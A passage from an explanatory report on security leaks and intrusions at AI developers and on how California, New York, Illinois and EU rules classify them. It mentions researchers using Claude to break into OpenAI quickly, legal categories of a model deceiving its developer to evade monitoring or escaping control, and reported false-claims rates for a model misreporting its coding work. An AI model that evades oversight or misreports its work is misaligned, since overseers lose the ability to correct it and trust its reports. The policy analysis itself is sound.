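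Employees pose a different risk from outsiders because they already have access that an outsider would have to steal. In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room where staff discussed research and product plans, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. Employees found the device on 30 September, after it had been there for about two days.

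OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that he faces up to five years in prison if convicted. According to The Indian Express, a court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to look for information about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The alleged target may therefore have been business plans as much as technology. If the charge is true, OpenAI had a disloyal insider, but a hidden microphone is little evidence of whether he could have copied a model.

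Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools and did not always check the changes for security problems. A flaw in these tools may be more relevant to the weights than a mistake in a public package, because it could bring an attacker closer to the systems that run unreleased models. OpenAI says it now reviews such tools regularly.

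The intruders in the known cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, including the 2023 hacker, apparently never reached the weights. But Hacktron stopped on purpose, and Cathedral says it limited what it accessed, so their intrusions don't show whether a real thief could have gone further.

### Thefts that nobody announces

The public record also overrepresents leaks that people can't or don't want to hide. Accidental exposures are visible from the start. Security companies publicise their successes to attract customers, and Hacktron also hoped to gain access to one of OpenAI's less restricted models. A spy who had copied a model's weights, by contrast, would want to keep it secret.

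Victims can also be slow to disclose a breach. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI about 15 months after the company told its staff. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote to the board after the breach, arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident before he joined. It later told Reuters that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

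Ranking developers by their known leaks is misleading. Anthropic distributes Claude Code to customers around the world, so a mistake in the package becomes public within hours. A rival that runs its software only on its own servers could make equally serious mistakes without outsiders noticing, so its lack of known leaks doesn't prove that its weights are safer.

### How far one leak should move an estimate

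A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much a code leak should change an observer's opinion of a developer's weight security. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the developer has weak weight security, meaning that a well-funded criminal group could steal its weights. Such a developer would fail a standard roughly equivalent to RAND's third security level.

Now suppose that 60 percent of developers with weak weight security are careless about publishing files, compared with 40 percent of those with strong weight security. Careless publishers have a 50 percent chance of leaking code in any year, and careful ones have a 10 percent chance. The chance of a leak in one year is then:

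- with weak weight security: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34
- with strong weight security: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

A leak is therefore 0.34 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.31 times as likely if weight security is weak. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, the observer multiplies the original odds of weak security by this ratio. The odds rise from 40:60, or 0.67, to about 0.87, so one leak should raise the observer's estimate from 40 to 47 percent.

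More leaks of the same kind add very little evidence about the security of the weights. They make it more certain that the developer publishes files carelessly, but even complete certainty about that would raise the estimate only to 50 percent. An observer who overlooked this shared cause and treated each leak as independent evidence would become far too pessimistic.

| Leaks, one per year | Chance of weak weight security, allowing for the shared cause | Chance if the observer wrongly treats each leak as separate evidence |
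|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 49% | 53% |
| 5 | 50% | 72% |

A cause that also affects the weights is much stronger evidence of weak weight security than packaging mistakes are. Suppose ordinary staff accounts can copy the weights at 60 percent of developers with weak weight security but only 10 percent of those with strong weight security. If an inspection finds this flaw at a developer, the odds that its weight security is weak rise sixfold, from 0.67 to 4, which raises the estimated probability from 40 to 80 percent.

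Anthropic's two leaks in March both came from mistakes in publishing files, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone. The accounts from OpenAI's staff are stronger evidence, because managers who put speed ahead of security could neglect the weights as well as the code. Those managers could also make an exception for the weights, and outsiders have no good way to find out whether they do.

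### What the developers changed

OpenAI has made the larger publicly known changes. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, now leads an internal effort to secure its systems. One of Reuters' sources said Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August, which matches the figure Greg Brockman gave the Wall Street Journal. The company also restricted access to sensitive research. After Hacktron's intrusion, it told CBS News that it had "narrowed the permissions" on the forum's sign-in tokens and revoked the affected ones.

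The new token permissions close one route into the company. Restricting access and assigning more engineers to security could also protect the weights, depending on what those engineers work on. OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company's recent actions showed that its security programme was working. Another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the New York Times that OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster".

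In early November, OpenAI announced another internal effort to improve security. Cathedral, the company that had broken into Anthropic, would use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*, OpenAI also raised its rewards for outsiders who report flaws, to as much as $172,000 for exceptional findings. It had paid Hacktron $6,500. If Cathedral tried to copy a model's weights, the result would be much better evidence of how secure the weights are than another code leak, but OpenAI did not mention weights in its short announcement or promise to publish the results.

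Anthropic's known changes mostly address particular failures. It closed the file store in March and promised more automation in Claude Code's release process. After Cathedral's intrusion, it took the affected business software offline until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. The company said that its monitoring had detected some of Cathedral's activity before the researchers reported it, and that it had cut off their access the same day. Early detection would help against a theft of weights too, although Cathedral's agents had already reached private messages.

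Attackers are also getting faster. Pedhapati estimated that the OpenAI intrusion would have taken him two to three months without AI. With Claude, his team needed less than three days, and he thought newer models could cut this to less than one day. Stronger defences can slow a developer's own research, so each company must decide how much delay to accept. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research organisation, questioned whether society should be comfortable leaving that decision to developers.

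## How laws and company safety policies classify leaks

Three US states and the European Commission have set rules that limit developers' discretion in classifying leaks, but these rules mostly concern model weights. A company usually does not have to report a leak of its source code. Under the three state laws, it may not have to report even a leak of a frontier model's weights unless someone is hurt.

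### The American state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a public collection of AI laws, gives its wording. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

1. "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury" (exfiltration means copying them out)
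2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a frontier model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

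The definition doesn't mention source code. A code leak could count only under the second item, through its consequences, and that connection would be hard to establish. If a thief used stolen training methods to build a dangerous model, the harm would come from the thief's model rather than from that of the developer whose methods were stolen.

The injury condition also excludes many thefts of weights, because a single injury satisfies it but financial loss does not. If criminals used a stolen model to empty bank accounts, the first item would not apply, and the second would apply only if losses exceeded $1 billion.

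Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, the 24-hour deadline doesn't cover a recent theft of model weights, even though it seems designed for one, because a theft isn't a critical safety incident until someone is hurt. A court or regulator might interpret the law more broadly.

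Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, whether or not anyone has been injured. The law requires the framework to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer, but not how they protect code.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a wider reporting trigger. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, it covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including the compromise or release of weights, so a developer might have had to report a theft before anyone was hurt. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026.

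The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the injury condition, but shortens the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage, so investors' losses after a leak could not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

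Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 and also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that one chamber had passed uses the same definition and a 72-hour deadline. The final wording is probably very close, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the enacted definitions closely track those of the other two states.

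MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to weights as reportable but omits the injury condition, which makes the reporting duty sound much wider than it is.

Illinois adds an independent audit. The earlier version of the bill would require large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028 and show it unredacted documents. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its published practices for protecting weights.

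### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way to meet them. Developers who sign it promise adequate security for "their models and their physical infrastructure", to guard against theft and unauthorised release or access.

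Signatories' security has to withstand a group of about ten experienced attackers who spend several months and up to €1 million, a standard close to RAND's third security level. It also has to cover insiders, and the drafters put accidental leaks of a model in that category. Signatories should keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and set alerts for copying to devices the company doesn't manage. They should also check training data for signs of tampering.

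The code of practice's detailed security rules apply to model weights, though its general measures, such as strong sign-in rules and prompt software updates, also give research code some protection. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since leaking it would add little risk.

The reporting rules are broader than the American ones. Signatories must report a "serious cybersecurity breach", including exfiltration of weights, within five days, even if nobody is injured. The glossary defines exfiltration as unauthorised access to or transfer of "weights or associated assets" from secure storage, so access counts even if the intruder takes nothing.

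The glossary doesn't define "associated assets". The phrase could mean only the files needed to run the weights, or it could include the code that trained them. The drafters wanted readers to interpret the document in light of its purpose of reducing large-scale risks from AI. This favours including research code that would help someone rebuild a dangerous model. Ordinary product code hardly fits either reading.

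A leak can also matter without being a serious incident. Before selling a model, signatories give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. They must update that report if something materially undermines the explanation. Leaked code that showed how to defeat an important filter might undermine it.

An invented case shows how the rules differ. A developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that someone has copied a frontier model's weights. On 3 June, it learns that a criminal has used the copy to injure a person. For each rule, the table shows when the developer's first report would be due under a literal reading and how leaked code is usually treated.

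| Rules | Product code | Research code | Weights | First report due in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Not covered | Not covered | Only if someone is killed or injured | 18 June |
| New York | Not covered | Not covered | Only if someone is killed or injured | 6 June |
| Illinois | Not covered | Not covered | Only if someone is killed or injured | 6 June |
| European code | Probably not covered | Unclear | Covered without injury | 6 March |

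For three months, only European authorities would be entitled to a report. The American reports might never be filed if nobody connected the injury to the stolen model.

### What the companies promise

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and safety measures for each. For models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, developers should make a strong argument that misuse of their products or "theft of model weights" won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. For the most dangerous abilities, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's fourth level.

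These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It plans to maintain or improve its existing protections and fund ambitious security research. The thresholds refer to stolen or modified weights, not stolen training methods.

Anthropic has elsewhere treated algorithmic secrets as worth guarding. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) still lists security plans from October 2024 that include limits on which employees can see "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings engineers choose for a training run). The company also planned to monitor access to weights and "high value IP". But it called these plans non-binding, so they do not commit it to protecting research code to any particular standard.

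OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on AI abilities that create new risks of severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. By that logic, stolen research code matters to the extent that it helps someone obtain a model with those abilities. OpenAI therefore has a reason to protect its algorithmic secrets, but a stronger reason to protect a finished model. In a critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch wanted OpenAI to say which attackers it did and did not plan to withstand.

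OpenAI covers its legal duties in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has sections on critical safety incidents, external reporting and security. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European code, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation. In August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

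Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, also directs its security measures at the theft of weights.

### Two leaks under these definitions

No authority is known to have ruled on the exposure of Claude Code or the intrusion into OpenAI's repository, so any classification is an interpretation. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in effect, which leaves California's law and the European code to consider.

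The Claude Code exposure was almost certainly not a critical safety incident under California law. The package contained no weights, and nobody has reported a resulting death, injury or loss of control. Criminals used the leak's publicity to steal passwords, but that isn't bodily injury, and no frontier model did it. The false-claims rates in the engineers' comments don't change this classification, because a model that misreports its coding work isn't necessarily trying to escape its developer's monitoring.

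The European code probably didn't require Anthropic to report the exposure as a serious incident, because Anthropic published the file itself and the source code therefore did not really come from "secure storage". Anthropic would have had to revise its risk report only if the leak had seriously weakened its case for the model's safety. That seems unlikely, because the package did not contain the filters on Anthropic's servers. Under Anthropic's own policy, the exposure was not a theft of weights.

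The intrusion at OpenAI also falls outside California's definition because, by the available accounts, the repository held no weights and nobody was hurt. Even if the researchers had reached the weights, OpenAI would not have had to report the intrusion unless it led to an injury.

The intrusion is a closer case in Europe. The repository reportedly held algorithmic secrets, and access alone can be enough. If training code is an "associated asset" and the breach was serious, OpenAI had to report it within five days of learning of it, by about 30 July. However, the code of practice refers to "exfiltration of model weights", which would be an odd description of a case in which nobody accessed any weights. The researchers also stopped early and told OpenAI what they had done. The narrower reading, which excludes the intrusion, seems more natural, but a regulator could reasonably choose the broader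 one.

The European deadlines apply when the involvement of a signatory's model "directly or indirectly" led to a listed incident, and the list includes cyberattacks. Hacktron's researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI, so Anthropic may have had a duty to report the breach if it was serious enough, even if OpenAI had no such duty.

The first item in the state laws also excludes unauthorised changes to a system prompt, like the one that altered Grok's answers in May 2025, because they do not modify weights. It excludes the theft of a signing key as well. Poisoned training data is harder to classify because it changes the weights only when the developer trains on it.

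### How the OECD labelled the cases

The OECD, whose incident monitor collects news about AI, classifies an event as an incident if it has caused harm and as a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. Violations of intellectual property rights count as harm, so the OECD can classify a code theft as an incident even if SB 53 does not cover it.

The monitor contains at least two entries on the Claude Code leak. One is labelled an incident because of the harm to intellectual property. The other, OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release*, is labelled a hazard because criminals might misuse Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in software. The leak is not part of the reason for the hazard label, and appears in that entry only because the news coverage combined the two stories.

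The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* classifies the Mistral case as an incident, again because of intellectual property. Its summary says the stolen repositories contained training data, which goes further than the public evidence.

AI wrote the explanations in these entries, and the OECD warns that they are not its official views. A measure of danger from AI based on the monitor's incident count would include some ordinary thefts of business information.

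### Whether companies should have to report code leaks

People who favour a wider reporting duty can point to the purpose of the existing one. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* says governments need to hear about critical incidents so they can "intervene before they escalate into catastrophic outcomes". A rule that requires a report only after someone is injured works against that purpose. This objection is hard to answer when weights are stolen, because a government has the best chance of limiting the damage in the first days after the theft.

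The argument extends to research code if stolen methods can help someone build a dangerous model. Companies also have little reason to disclose security incidents voluntarily. AI Lab Watch notes that OpenAI has declined to share them, and the public learned of a 2023 intrusion at the company from a newspaper.

Confidential reporting would reduce the harm to companies. California, New York and Illinois already exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and their agencies must publish yearly summaries without identifying details. If the reports included code thefts, outsiders could learn how often they happen without learning which company had which weakness. Existing personal-data laws offer a precedent, because a compromise of the data triggers them. MS Law Group compares the Illinois deadlines to those laws.

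The main objection to a wider reporting duty is that it would be vague. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She meant the bill as a whole, but the complaint applies well to code. A large developer has thousands of repositories and scripts, and if it had to report every unauthorised viewing of any of them, officials would struggle to pick out the few serious cases. A report on the Claude Code leak would have told them only what was widely known online within hours.

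A collection of reports about security failures would also be a tempting target for spies. A developer might invite fewer outside researchers to test its systems if it had to file a report and risk a penalty each time they broke in. There is no evidence yet on how large that effect would be, and regulators could exempt authorised tests.

These objections are much stronger against a duty to report all code leaks than against a narrow one. A workable rule could require developers to immediately report any theft of frontier weights and any intrusion into systems where someone could copy unpublished training methods or change a model before release. It would exclude packaging mistakes like Anthropic's. The rule would still be hard to draft, because a company often doesn't know in the first days what an intruder saw.

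New York may be able to require more reporting without a new law. The amended act lets the state's new AI office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, although a developer could argue that this power doesn't extend to events outside the statutory definition. California has less freedom to do this, because the annual review its Department of Technology must begin by 1 January 2027 covers which models and developers the law applies to, not what counts as a critical safety incident.
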